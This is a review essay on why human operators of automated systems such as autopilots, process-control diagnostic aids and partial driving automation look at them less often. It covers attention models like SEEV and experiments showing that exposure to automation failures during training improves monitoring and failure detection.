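# Getting operators to look at automated systems again: interventions and whether they improve failure detection

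## What visual sampling is and why operators of automated systems look less often

Pilots, plant operators and, more recently, drivers supervise machines that do work people once did by hand. Supervising means checking now and then that the machine is still working properly. When a machine seldom fails, its supervisors tend to check it less, and they occasionally miss a failure.

An Eastern Air Lines jet crashed near Miami on 29 December 1972, killing about a hundred people. During the approach, a light that should have confirmed that the nose wheel was down did not come on. The crew broke off the approach, set the autopilot to hold 2,000 feet and turned their attention to the light. While they worked on it, the autopilot stopped holding the altitude, most likely because someone had leaned against a control column, and the aircraft began to descend too gently for anyone to feel. The altimeters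 showed the loss of height throughout the descent. A single chime sounded, but nobody responded to it. The first officer remarked on the altitude only seconds before impact.

Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review of research on complacency, gives this accident as an example of task distraction. She cites Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which American flight crews and controllers send confidential reports. Failure to monitor was the largest problem, and the most common reason for it was that another task had taken the pilot's attention, as happened to the Miami crew. Over-reliance on the automation was a separate and less common reason. The proportions should be treated with some caution because the reports are people's own accounts of their lapses.

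Engineers, trainers and regulators have since tried many ways to get operators to look more often. It is fairly easy to check whether operators then do so, but harder to tell whether they also catch more failures or only glance to satisfy whoever is monitoring them. Answering the harder question requires a few definitions first.

### Terms

Visual sampling is looking at a source of information from time to time to check its state. People have to sample because the eye sees fine detail only in a small area around the point of gaze. An operator with six instruments, for example, can read only one at a time.

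Failure detection is noticing that the automation has gone wrong and recognising that action is needed, in time to act. An operator who sees an odd reading and attributes it to a faulty sensor has not detected the failure. Neither has an operator who works out what happened too late to correct it.

A silent failure is an automation failure that comes without a warning, so operators can detect it only by monitoring the system themselves. Tan and colleagues study a gradual version, in which a system becomes less reliable without any explicit sign of the change. The operator has to infer the change from a few scattered errors, some due to chance, while carrying on with the task. The Miami descent was nearly a silent failure, because apart from the chime, the only evidence of it was on instruments that somebody had to look at.

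Researchers distinguish two errors that come from relying on automation: omission errors, where operators fail to act because the automation gave no alert, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong recommendation from it. Looking less often affects omission errors most directly, because nothing prompts the operator to look. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants monitored several automated displays. They failed to notice real problems the automation had missed about 2.5 times as often as they failed to notice its false alarms. This suggests that the prompt matters, since a false alarm draws attention to what needs checking.

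Partial automation steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise throughout. It corresponds to Level 2 on the scale of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. It exposes people to silent failures in everyday driving, although they have no professional training in monitoring and may watch the system work correctly for hours at a stretch.

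### When looking less counts as complacency

In ordinary speech, complacency is an attitude. The Aviation Safety Reporting System also uses the word that way, and its definition, as Gawron quotes it, starts from self-satisfaction and an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Human-factors researchers have moved towards defining complacency by behaviour, as checking automation less often than the situation calls for and therefore missing failures or noticing them late.

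The usual reference is a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, restate the conditions under which monitoring counts as complacent:

1. A human operator is monitoring an automated system.
2. The operator monitors less often than is optimal, or less often than some normative rate.
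3. The insufficient monitoring leads to a failure of performance, such as a missed or late response.

The second condition is the difficult one, because it requires a standard for "often enough". Many experiments have not used one. Merritt and colleagues point out that researchers have often treated a missed failure, or a very slow response to one, as complacency in itself. This is close to circular, because complacency cannot explain a miss if the miss is the evidence that the operator was complacent.

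Suppose a failure stays correctable for two minutes, and an operator looks at the relevant gauge every five minutes. If the failure is equally likely to begin at any moment, she will look in time in 40 percent of cases. One operator with this habit may therefore catch a failure that another with the same habit misses, and it would be odd to call only the second complacent. Perhaps neither is. If the system almost never fails, a miss does little harm, and the operator's other work suffers whenever she looks away from it, then looking every five minutes could be the best way to divide her attention, but the same habit would be negligent on a system that fails weekly with fatal results.

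How often an operator should check an automated system depends on how often it fails, how long a failure stays correctable, how serious a missed failure would be and what else needs watching. Formal models of attention use factors like these to predict where people look. Without a standard based on such factors, a researcher can show that an operator looked less than before, or less than someone else, but not that she looked too little.

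The example also assumes that a look during those two minutes is enough to reveal the failure. But people sometimes look at a failure without recognising it, and an operator who does this could still look as often as any standard requires. The second and third conditions therefore don't always hold together, and an intervention may make operators look more often without reducing the number of failures they miss.

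### The 1993 experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that automation degrades monitoring in this way. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They had two manual tasks, which were making continuous small corrections to keep a marker on its target and managing the fuel supply. Their third task was to monitor the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. An automated routine detected malfunctions, and participants had to catch any it missed, which were silent failures in the sense above.

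Parasuraman and colleagues varied the routine's reliability, which they defined as the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes under automation, by which time the participants with varying reliability had worked at both levels, those with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures.

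The experiment mainly compared constant with varying reliability, and the constant conditions included a routine that performed consistently badly. Later accounts tend to describe the result as a finding about very reliable machines. Merritt and colleagues, for instance, summarise it as complacency being greatest when reliability is both high and constant. One possible explanation for the result is that people settle on an estimate of how good a system is and stop revising it unless something changes. A system that visibly gets better and worse would give them a reason to keep checking. The results fit this explanation but do not establish it, because the experiment measured detected failures, not what participants believed.

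In a second experiment, system monitoring was the only task. Participants detected malfunctions very efficiently, and the reliability of the automation made no difference. They could evidently see and understand the malfunctions, and automation alone did not make them inattentive. Detection suffered when automation was combined with other work that competed for their attention.

Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded from the wider literature that complacency appears under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one. They found it in both experts and novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Pilots and drivers nearly always have something else to do, so the single-task result rarely applies to them.

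Most laboratory studies in this field use automation that fails far more often than a commercial autopilot, so that experimenters can observe enough failures in a half-hour session. If people look less as failures become rarer, the effect could well be larger outside the laboratory, but these experiments can't show how much larger.

### Why operators look less

The competing-task explanation has the best support. A manual task visibly deteriorates as soon as the operator neglects it, while a reliable automated one nearly always looks fine after a minute's inattention. It may therefore be sensible for operators to look at the manual task instead, as Merritt and colleagues note, but they still discover the rare automation failure later.

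It is less clear how finely people adjust their looking to reliability. If they adjusted it well, they would look most at the system that fails most. Participants in *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* monitored displays that were 70, 85 and 95 percent reliable, and eye tracking showed that they spread their attention fairly evenly among them. Their detection of failures also hardly changed with reliability, but it got worse when the workload was high, which agrees with the 1993 result. Perhaps people notice that a system has changed more readily than that one of three systems is somewhat worse than the others, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle that.

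Individual differences play some part. Gawron describes a study by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 undergraduates did a similar set of tasks, monitoring an automated system while tracking and managing fuel by hand. Those who scored above the median on a questionnaire about attitudes to automation, meant to measure a person's potential for complacency, were worse at both monitoring the automated system and tracking. The tracking result is hard to explain with the simplest version of the competing-task account, because people who had merely moved their attention from the automated task to the manual ones should have done better at the manual ones. The questionnaire scores also correlated strongly (0.71) with a measure of everyday lapses such as failing to notice road signs, so the questionnaire may partly have measured general inattentiveness.

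### How researchers measure looking

Researchers record visual sampling in two main ways. In eye tracking, a camera follows the eyes and software calculates where the gaze falls. The researcher marks out an area around each instrument, then measures how often the gaze enters it, how long it stays and how long it is away between visits. In the other method, each reading is hidden behind a cover on the screen, and the computer logs every time the operator clicks or presses a key to open one. The log leaves little doubt about what information the operator had available, but a click takes more effort than a glance, so people may check less than they would on an open display. Eye tracking leaves the display unchanged, but an operator can notice a flash or a movement at the edge of vision without the tracker recording a look.

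Both methods are better than inferring inattention from a missed failure. Merritt and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which operators who missed automation errors had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process than operators who caught them. This is some of the more direct evidence that reduced looking and missed failures occur together. However, the two groups may also have differed in skill or interest, so the studies do not show that operators who missed failures would have caught them if something had made them look more.

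Gaze records and logs of openings do not show what the operator took in. An operator may look at an altimeter to check the altitude, or may rest his eyes on it while thinking about a warning light, and both looks can produce the same data. The records also do not show why an operator did not act. Gawron reports an experiment by Riley in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid throughout a period when it was failing. Some may not have noticed the failure, while others may have noticed and decided to keep using the aid. Counting their looks would not show which pilots had noticed.

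Asking people how often they monitor a system is easier than recording where they look, but less direct. Merritt and colleagues gave 475 online respondents a new questionnaire on attitudes to automation, then asked how often they would monitor automated systems in imagined high-workload situations. Attitudes to monitoring predicted the answers moderately well (an absolute correlation of 0.42), but attitudes to using automation to lighten one's workload did not. Both measures are self-reports, so the correlation is weak evidence of where these people would look at work.

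### The interventions and the causes they address

Interventions to get operators looking again address different reasons they look less. Failure-exposure training lets operators experience real automation failures, on the theory that they look less because they have never seen the system fail. Adaptive task allocation shifts a task between operator and automation during work, to break up long passive stretches in which the operator has no reason to check. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, presents it as a way to keep the benefits of automation with fewer of the drawbacks. Redesigned displays are meant to make looking easier and changes harder to miss. They put information nearer to where the operator already looks, or raise its salience, meaning how strongly it draws the eye by brightness, colour, motion or sudden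 onset. Scan training is for operators who do not know where or when to look, and sometimes uses eye-movement modelling examples, which are recordings of an expert's gaze. Attention reminders prompt drivers distracted by other activities to look at the road or hold the wheel. Because drivers often do not notice their own lapses, a driver monitoring system uses sensors such as a camera to infer whether the driver is attending. Escalation and lockout add a penalty for looking away where there was none. If the driver ignores a reminder, the system gives stronger alerts, then slows the car, and finally locks the driver out of the automation.

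## What attention models predict each intervention will do

Anyone who redesigns a display or installs a reminder relies on some theory of why people look where they do. The SEEV model, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues have developed since 2001, expresses such a theory as a formula. It uses salience, effort, expectancy and value to predict how an operator will divide visual attention among areas of interest, such as an altimeter or the road ahead.

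### The SEEV formula

Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built the model into a NASA program that simulates pilots at work. They write it as a weighted sum:

P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

P(AOI) is the probability that the operator attends to a given area of interest. The capital letters stand for properties of the display or its surroundings, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each property affects the operator's attention. The sum is strictly a score rather than a probability, because the formula doesn't keep it between 0 and 1.

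In the NASA program, salience (S) is a property of events, so an instrument is salient only while it flashes an alert. Scores run from 1, for a change with no increase in brightness, to 4, for repeated flashing. Effort (EF) is the work of moving the eyes and head, and is the only term that makes a look less likely. The program calculates effort by dividing the angle between the current and new points of gaze by 90 degrees, with a maximum score of 1.

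Expectancy (EX) is how much the operator expects to find something new in a given place. Modellers can't observe this directly, so they use the rate at which events occur there. In turbulence, for example, the horizon line on a light aircraft's attitude indicator moves constantly, and the pilot watches it closely. During a controlled descent, the altimeter reading falls at a constant rate, so the pilot expects no change in that rate and modellers set expectancy to zero.

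Value (V) is the importance of the information, or the consequences of missing it. To calculate an area's value, Gore and colleagues multiply the importance of each task by the area's relevance to that task, then add the results. In their example, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8, and holding speed and heading has an importance of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to avoiding a collision and 0.1 to holding speed and heading, so its value is 0.50. The primary flight display is relevant only to holding speed and heading, and its value is 0.08.

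### Why reliable automation lowers looking

Automation reduces variation in whatever it controls. A driver who steers by hand sees the car drift and keeps correcting it. When the car steers itself, most of the drift disappears, so she sees less change when she looks at the road. Each uneventful drive also gives her another reason to expect nothing from the next look. Both effects lower expectancy, so the model predicts that she will look less, even if she knows a failure could kill her.

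Drivers' behaviour over time fits this. AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* found that drivers with more experience of partial automation felt more comfortable using it without monitoring it closely. In the accompanying study of everyday driving, the cars also issued more warnings as participants gained experience.

However, the event rate of a display is a poor measure of the failure rate of the automation behind it. An altimeter hardly moves while an autopilot holds the altitude, whether that autopilot fails once a month or once in a career. To predict monitoring for silent failures, a modeller has to estimate what the operator believes about the automation, which the modeller can't get from the display alone.

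SEEV also suggests a possible standard for what counts as "often enough" in the definition of complacency. Fortmann, Suck and colleagues report in *Developing a Feedback System to Augment Monitoring Performance of Aircraft Pilots* that Wickens argues expectancy and value alone should drive adequate monitoring. By that standard, an operator has to weigh how serious a missed failure would be against how rarely such failures occur.

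### Adding or multiplying expectancy and value

How far a failure's seriousness can outweigh its rarity depends on how people combine expectancy and value. The formula above adds them. Another version multiplies them, as economists do when they calculate expected value from probability and payoff.

Suppose an instructor convinces an operator that a display matters more than he thought, raising its value from 0.5 to 1. With weights of 1, the additive score rises by 0.5 at any expectancy. The multiplicative score rises by 0.45 if expectancy is 0.9, but by only 0.05 if it is 0.1. So if people multiply expectancy by value, operators supervising very reliable automation will hardly look at it more after being told how serious a failure would be, unless they also come to expect one.

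The evidence doesn't settle which version of the model is right. *Attentional models multitask pilot performance using advanced display technology*, by Wickens, Goh and colleagues, reports that an expected-value model accounted for 94 percent of the variance in the scanning of 12 instrument-rated pilots in a simulator. But this doesn't rule out the other version, because the two can give similar predictions when important displays are also busy ones.

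Garner, Bowman and Raymond (2020), in *Incentive value and spatial certainty combine additively to determine visual priorities*, tested the additive and multiplicative versions against each other. Participants saw two circles, and each circle's colour showed how much they would earn for identifying a letter if it appeared in that circle. A cue then indicated the more likely side, and its reliability varied between blocks from 60 percent to well over 90 percent. Participants did better when the letter appeared in a high-value circle and when the cue was right, and the two benefits did not interact, as the additive version predicts. In a second experiment, the reward shrank the longer participants took to answer, which made multiplying the more profitable strategy, but the results still favoured adding.

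This is good evidence about attention within a single short trial, but weaker evidence about monitoring for hours, where the operator has to remember to look without a cue.

### What each intervention changes

Redesigned displays change effort and salience. Moving an instrument from 60 degrees off the line of sight to 15 degrees cuts its effort score from 0.67 to 0.17 in the NASA program. *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces* (Steelman and McCarley, 2017) recommends using attention models to narrow down the possible layouts. Salience is harder to use against silent failures, because a system can't flash a warning about a failure it hasn't detected. Designers can still make the underlying process easier to see, so that an abnormal movement stands out.

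Failure-exposure training changes expectancy. In the modelling literature, *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) provides some indirect evidence on this from 25 pooled flight-simulator studies of unexpected events. Pilots missed 50 percent of events outside the window when the event was the first in the experiment, but only 23 percent when they had already met another. For events inside the cockpit, they missed 41 percent in both cases. Earlier exposure may therefore improve detection only in some locations. Even the improvement outside the window may be partly an artefact, since many of the first-event studies used a display that drew pilots' eyes down into the cockpit.

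Adaptive task allocation should make operators look at the display more while they control the task, because the display then responds to their actions and neglecting it has immediate consequences. Nothing in SEEV implies that the extra looking will continue once the automation resumes, unless the manual period has changed what operators expect of it. Scan training tries to correct operators' estimates of where changes occur and which ones matter, without changing the display.

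Attention reminders and lockouts change the value of looking. A reminder is also a salient event, but it draws attention to the alert, and the driver must still find whatever is wrong on the road. A lockout gives the driver the extra task of keeping the automation available. Looking at the road almost always achieves this by meeting the camera's requirement, however rare failures are, so even the multiplicative version of the value calculation above predicts more glances.

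A lockout rewards the driver for glancing, whether or not she would have recognised a failure. The cockpit system that Fortmann and colleagues designed also relies on glances alone. An eye tracker records how long the pilot has neglected each information source, and a tablet prompts him to check any source he has neglected for longer than the limit for that phase of flight. For the primary flight display, the limit is 10 seconds during landing and two minutes in cruise. The system counts a look of 200 milliseconds as a check, on the assumption that people attend to what they look at.

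Drivers learn rules of this kind. *Finding windows of opportunity*, a study of how drivers adapt to the safeguards in partial automation, found that drivers responded to alerts faster over time and that fewer alerts escalated in the second half of the study. The study recorded 16 lockouts in all. Drivers also spent more time on other activities and looked away from the road more, which set off more initial reminders. Counting only escalations would therefore wrongly suggest that the safeguard had made them more attentive.

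### From a glance to a detected failure

Wickens and colleagues divide the response to an unexpected event into noticing, diagnosing and responding. Adding looking at the start gives four steps: the operator has to look while the failure is still correctable, notice what is abnormal, judge it to be a failure that needs action, and act in time. SEEV mostly describes the first step. An extension called N-SEEV also predicts noticing. Its predictions correlated at 0.73 with the miss rates in the pooled simulator studies, which is encouraging, although the comparison covered only six conditions.

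An example with invented numbers shows how the links combine. A failure is visible for 10 seconds, and the operator glances at random, on average once every T seconds. The chance of at least one glance in time is 1 − e^(−10/T). Once he has looked, he notices the abnormality with probability 0.8, judges it correctly with probability 0.7 and acts in time with probability 0.9, so his chance of completing all three steps is about 0.50.

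| Average interval between glances | Chance of looking in time | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 5 seconds | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| 2 seconds | 0.99 | 0.50 |

An intervention that gets the operator to glance every 5 seconds instead of every 20 more than doubles detection. Glancing even more often adds little and cannot raise detection above 0.50. If training raised the third link, judgement, from 0.7 to 0.9, an operator who glanced every 5 seconds would detect 0.56 of failures. For an operator who glances every 20 seconds, the same training would raise detection only from 0.20 to 0.25, because he mostly fails to look at all.

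The example assumes that the later links stay fixed when glances become more frequent, but they might get worse. If operators glance quickly just to satisfy a camera, and the chance of noticing falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the probability of detection at one glance every 5 seconds is 0.22, which eliminates nearly all the gain.

They might also get better, since an operator who looks often tends to see a failure earlier and has more time to act. A second glance may also catch what the first one missed. If every glance gave the operator an independent chance to notice the failure and judge it correctly, the ceiling would rise from 0.50 to 0.90, which is the probability of acting in time. How far the ceiling actually rises depends largely on whether an operator who misjudges a failure at the first glance will misjudge it again at the next.

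In at least one set of real data, detection suffered even though the eyes were in roughly the right place. A head-up display projects flight information onto glass in front of the pilot, so that he can read it while facing the outside world. In the pooled studies, pilots missed 36 percent of outside events with a head-up display and 27 percent without one, although effort alone would predict fewer misses with the display. The difference did not hold for the first unexpected event of an experiment, and the studies differed in other ways, but the result is still a reason not to equate the direction of gaze with detection.

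### How expectations change what an operator sees

Predictive processing, a theory from neuroscience, suggests why repeated glances might repeat the same mistake. *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017) applies it to driving. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts sensory input and responds mainly to errors in its predictions. It can remove an error by revising the prediction or by acting to make the prediction come true. For instance, a driver following another car at a steady distance predicts that the car ahead will keep looking the same size. If it starts to look bigger, she can accept that the gap is closing, brake until the car stops growing, or do both.

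Higher-level predictions, about what kind of situation this is, shape lower-level ones. Engström and colleagues describe a driver who goes straight on from a right-turn-only lane. He has a green light and expects no trouble, so everything he sees fits his belief that he has the right of way. When other drivers sound their horns, he has to find a new explanation, and only then realises he is in the wrong lane.

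The same reasoning extends to partial automation. A driver who steers and brakes for herself sees a stationary car growing larger and treats it as something she must deal with. A driver who relies on the automation sees the same growth but expects his car to close in and then brake, so there is no prediction error to prompt him to act. He may look repeatedly and reach the same conclusion each time, until the obstacle is too close for it to be true. This could explain why some drivers in test-track trials have crashed with their eyes on the obstacle.

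In SEEV, expectation affects whether operators look, and in predictive processing it also affects how they judge what they see. A reminder can get them to look without changing that judgement. Failure-exposure training might change both, which is a reason to expect more from it, provided that what operators learn lasts through months of working automation.

### Results that would count against the models

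SEEV is hard to refute if researchers choose its weights after seeing the data, since some set of weights will fit almost any pattern of looking. If they fix the weights in advance, a finding that operators came to expect more failures but looked no more often would count against the model, provided the display and the consequences of a miss stayed the same. In the experiment with displays of 70, 85 and 95 percent reliability, people spread their attention evenly, which is some evidence against the model. But the displays may have changed equally often, or participants may never have learned which was least reliable, so a fair test would also have to measure what they expected.

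An experimenter could test the two versions of the formula against each other by making the consequences of a missed failure worse for people who supervise either a reliable or an unreliable system. It would be evidence against multiplication if both groups looked more by the same amount, and against addition if only the group with the unreliable system looked more.

The predictive-processing account is about what happens after an operator looks, so a test of it has to compare operators who looked at the same failure at the same time and for the same duration. If those who trusted the automation recognised the failure as often and as quickly as those who doubted it, the account would be wrong about monitoring. It would then be reasonable to hope that any intervention that gets operators to genuinely look again will also restore detection.

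## Experiments on training that exposes operators to automation failures

An instructor can tell operators that an automated system sometimes fails, or let them work with it until it does. Operators learn the same fact either way, but the two methods could have quite different effects if expectations govern where people look and how they interpret what they see. Operators who are only warned may still expect the system to work because they have watched it work for hours, whereas those who see it fail have that failure as part of their experience.

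Most of the laboratory evidence comes from a group at the Berlin Institute of Technology. In its experiments, participants supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, which keeps oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions within limits. Occasionally a valve blocks or a sensor breaks. When an automated aid detects a fault, it raises an alarm, names the cause and recommends a repair. Participants can check the aid's work against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each click opens one of these for ten seconds and is logged. Participants also have two competing tasks, recording a reading every minute and clicking on a symbol that appears at unpredictable times.

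In an early experiment with 24 participants, researchers exposed some to failures of an automated aid during training and only told the others that it could fail. To measure complacency, they recorded how much of the information needed to verify a diagnosis each participant opened. Participants who had experienced failures checked more, but the exposure did not eliminate complacency.

When the aid later gave false diagnoses, the participants who followed them (commission errors) tended to be those who had checked least. This finding compares individuals, who may also have differed in skill or interest, so it can't be treated as an effect of the training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that exposure to failures changes checking, but only indirect evidence that it prevents errors.

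### Transfer to other kinds of failure

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained people with silent failures, in which the aid missed a fault. Their 24 participants, all engineering students, first spent a session learning to find and manage faults by hand. In a second session they trained with the aid, and the experimenters warned everyone that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid then handled all ten training faults correctly for half of the participants, but missed two for the other half. The experimenters had the group that saw the misses write down every fault they noticed and gave them feedback, to make sure they knew the aid had failed.

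The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth. Bahner and colleagues counted an omission error if the aid missed a fault and the participant did not acknowledge it before a cabin reading passed its outer limit.

While the aid was reporting no fault, participants who had experienced misses opened about 19 items of information a minute, compared with about 14 for those who had only heard the warning. At the first miss, 18 percent of the exposed group made an omission error, compared with 80 percent of the warned group. The groups were tiny (the percentages fit 2 of 11 people and 8 of 10), but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. In this experiment, the intervention increased both looking and failure detection.

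It is less clear that participants detected more failures because they looked more. Those who caught the first miss had not opened significantly more information beforehand than those who did not. With so few participants, a real difference could easily have failed to reach significance. But exposure may also have changed how participants interpreted readings. Someone who has seen the pressure drift without an alarm has learned not to dismiss a drifting reading just because no alarm sounded.

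At the second miss, the two groups did about equally well, with omission errors of 22 percent in the warned group and 18 percent in the exposed group. By then the warned participants had experienced a failure themselves, and had apparently learned much the same thing from it as the exposed group had learned in training. The training was therefore better than the warning only at the first failure, though in a car or an aircraft that failure may be fatal.

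None of this carried over to the aid's diagnoses. Participants opened about 60 percent of the information needed to verify a diagnosis, with no difference between the groups. When the false diagnosis came, 74 percent followed it, with almost no difference between the groups, even though the aid had by then missed two faults in front of everyone and four in front of the exposed group.

The same separation seems to hold in the other direction. Bahner and colleagues describe earlier work in which participants who had trained with false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more while the aid was reporting nothing wrong. That comparison was exploratory, and its result conflicts with an older finding by Muir and Moray that distrust spreads from one function of a system to another. Whether distrust spreads may depend on how separate the functions seem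 to the operator.

Participants who had seen the aid miss faults during training had also seen it correctly diagnose every fault it did detect. They had no evidence against its diagnoses, so this isn't only a defect in how people learn. Bahner and colleagues consider it desirable for operators to distinguish between functions in this way, because their trust can then match how reliable each function is. However, an instructor doesn't know which function will fail next. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function, which is feasible for an aid that only raises alarms and makes diagnoses. A partially automated car can fail at faded lane markings, stationary vehicles, sharp curves and many combinations of these. Whether training could prepare drivers for all of them depends on how broadly drivers generalise from one failure, which the Berlin experiments don't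 show.

In a later experiment, participants trained with an aid that worked correctly, one that misdiagnosed faults or one that missed them. A week later, they worked for three hours in which they encountered both misdiagnoses and misses. Those who had trained with misses were very likely to accept a false diagnosis. Overall, participants made far more errors when the aid misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. Training with one kind of failure may make people more vulnerable to another, for instance because they learn to worry that an alarm will fail to appear and relax once it appears.

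### Why one failure outweighs many successes

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, examined how a single failure affects later behaviour. They used the same kind of simulation with 88 engineering students, who first had to pass a test of manual fault-finding. The experimenters told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check its diagnoses. For half of the participants, the first diagnosis of the working session was false. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final false one. Participants believed the session would last five half-hour blocks, but it lasted one or four, so they could not tell when it was about to end.

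After the early failure, participants' ratings of their trust in the aid fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Reichenbach and colleagues explain this with two feedback loops. In the first, each correct diagnosis makes the operator trust the aid a little more and check it a little less. Because the aid is nearly always right, checking less does no visible harm, so the operator keeps doing it. In the second, a failure reduces trust and increases checking, and this effect is much stronger.

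A calculation with invented numbers suggests why the failure has so much more influence. Suppose an operator thinks her aid is equally likely to be good, meaning right 99 percent of the time, or mediocre, meaning right 80 percent of the time. A correct diagnosis is weak evidence because both aids are usually right, and it multiplies the odds that the aid is good by only 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24. A false diagnosis is 20 times as likely from the mediocre aid (0.20/0.01), so it divides those odds by 20. Because 1.24 to the power 14 is about 20, even an operator who weighed the evidence perfectly would need about 14 correct diagnoses to offset one failure.

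However, participants' checking did not decline again as their trust recovered. Over the two-hour session, those who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4 percent of the information needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, compared with 92.0 percent for those who had not, and the difference did not shrink significantly. The calculation above doesn't explain this, but habit might, if people who start checking thoroughly after an early failure continue when they no longer feel much need to.

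The early failure also reduced commission errors. At the final false diagnosis, 2 of the 44 participants who had met an earlier failure accepted it, against 9 of the 44 who had not. The breakdown by length of session complicates this result:

| Correct diagnoses before the final false one | Errors without an earlier failure | Errors after an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
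| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the short session. After 20 correct diagnoses the groups differed by one person, which doesn't show that the protection lasted and is only weak evidence that it had gone. Reichenbach and colleagues have good evidence for their conclusion that the effect on checking persisted. The effect on errors may not have lasted as long, especially since 5 of the 11 people who accepted the false diagnosis had opened everything they needed to reject it.

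Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, also found that automation failures affect operators more strongly than reliable performance does. The same three researchers wrote both papers, so this is not independent confirmation.

### Training for drivers of partial automation

In most training, drivers read or hear what the system can't do but don't experience its failures in the car.

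Roberts and Ebadi (2020), in *Training to Improve Drivers’ Behavior When Partial Driving Automation Fails*, tested a training method that falls between instruction and exposure. The method, called 3M for "mistakes, mentoring, mastery", lets trainees make an error, explains it and has them try again. Trainees watched 14 traffic situations on a computer, each shown as seven two-second snapshots, and clicked a button if they thought the driver should take back control. In half of the situations, such as a construction zone or a cyclist crossing the road, the automation had reached its limits. Trainees who didn't click in these situations received an explanation and had up to three attempts.

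The experiment had 36 participants, most in their early twenties. One group received 3M training, another read the relevant parts of an owner's manual and took a test on them, and a placebo group learned about unrelated features such as parking sensors. All then drove a simulator with partial automation. Across the seven scenarios that required action, about 92 percent of the drivers with 3M training took back control successfully, compared with 27 percent of those who had read the manual and 24 percent of the placebo group. Reading the manual made almost no difference, even though these drivers had read it more recently and probably more carefully than most car owners do.

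The 3M result is striking, but several of the test scenarios closely resembled the training ones, and the construction zone and the oversized truck are described almost identically in both. A driver could do well by remembering that a construction zone means taking over, without noticing anything wrong with the automation. Drivers were also tested right after training, so the experiment did not measure retention. Roberts and Ebadi measured takeovers and had drivers rate their own situation awareness, which was highest after 3M training, but they did not measure gaze, so it is unknown whether the trained drivers looked at the road more or just judged what they saw differently.

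Roberts, Hanson and colleagues (2024) report the same pattern in *Evaluation of a 3M (mistakes, mentoring, and mastery) training program*, also with 36 participants and the same three groups. This looks like the same experiment, so it should probably not count as a replication.

Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, recorded drivers' gaze and exposed them to a surprise event in a real car. They varied what 96 participants heard about the car's steering assistance and, separately, how capable it was. Some participants heard that they would likely need to intervene, others that they might need to only in rare circumstances. Participants drove on public roads for about 45 minutes and then on a test track, where they sometimes sent text messages or watched a video. In the seventh of 12 runs, without any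 alert, the car either began to leave its lane or came up behind a vehicle that had suddenly slowed down. A safety driver in the back seat had hidden controls.

On public roads, the description of the system had no measurable effect on gaze, but drivers who had heard the system described as capable had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time. On the test track, the description affected gaze only when the steering assistance really was capable. Drivers who had heard it described as capable then kept their eyes off the road for 6.4 percentage points more of the time. The description therefore affected how closely drivers supervised the car, but it had no detectable effect on how quickly the surprise event was resolved.

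This null result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the event with the slow vehicle also counted as resolved if the car's cruise control matched that vehicle's speed without the driver acting. Several drivers watched the vehicle appear but did not brake, because they wanted to "see what the car would do".

The surprise event itself did change where drivers looked. Afterwards, the share of time they spent looking away from the road fell by 3.2 percentage points across all tasks, and by 8 points when they had a video to watch. They were also less likely to take their hands off the wheel, even though the experimenters had told them that no further surprise was planned. However, every driver went through an event, so there was no comparison group to rule out other changes over the session, such as boredom with the videos. Russell and colleagues also did not stage a second failure, so their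 experiment suggests that exposure gets drivers to look at the road again but can't show whether it helps them respond to the next failure.

A simulator experiment in Japan gave 55 drivers who had never used partial automation one of three briefings, each about five minutes long. One group heard only basic instructions, another heard how the system senses its surroundings and controls the car, and the third heard about the conditions that limit it. After 15 minutes of automated driving, the car ahead braked harder than the automation could handle, and an alert prompted the driver to take over.

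Drivers who had learned how the system works looked longer at the car's displays than drivers who had learned its limits or received basic instructions. The briefings made no difference to how systematically drivers scanned the road and mirrors. The median time to take over was 2.1 seconds for drivers who had learned how the system works, 2.8 seconds for those who had learned its limits and 2.7 seconds for those with basic instructions. Only the difference between 2.1 and 2.8 seconds was statistically significant. Learning the limits did not help, perhaps because they concerned things like rain and fog, which the simulated drive did not include, and drivers concluded that they had little to watch for.

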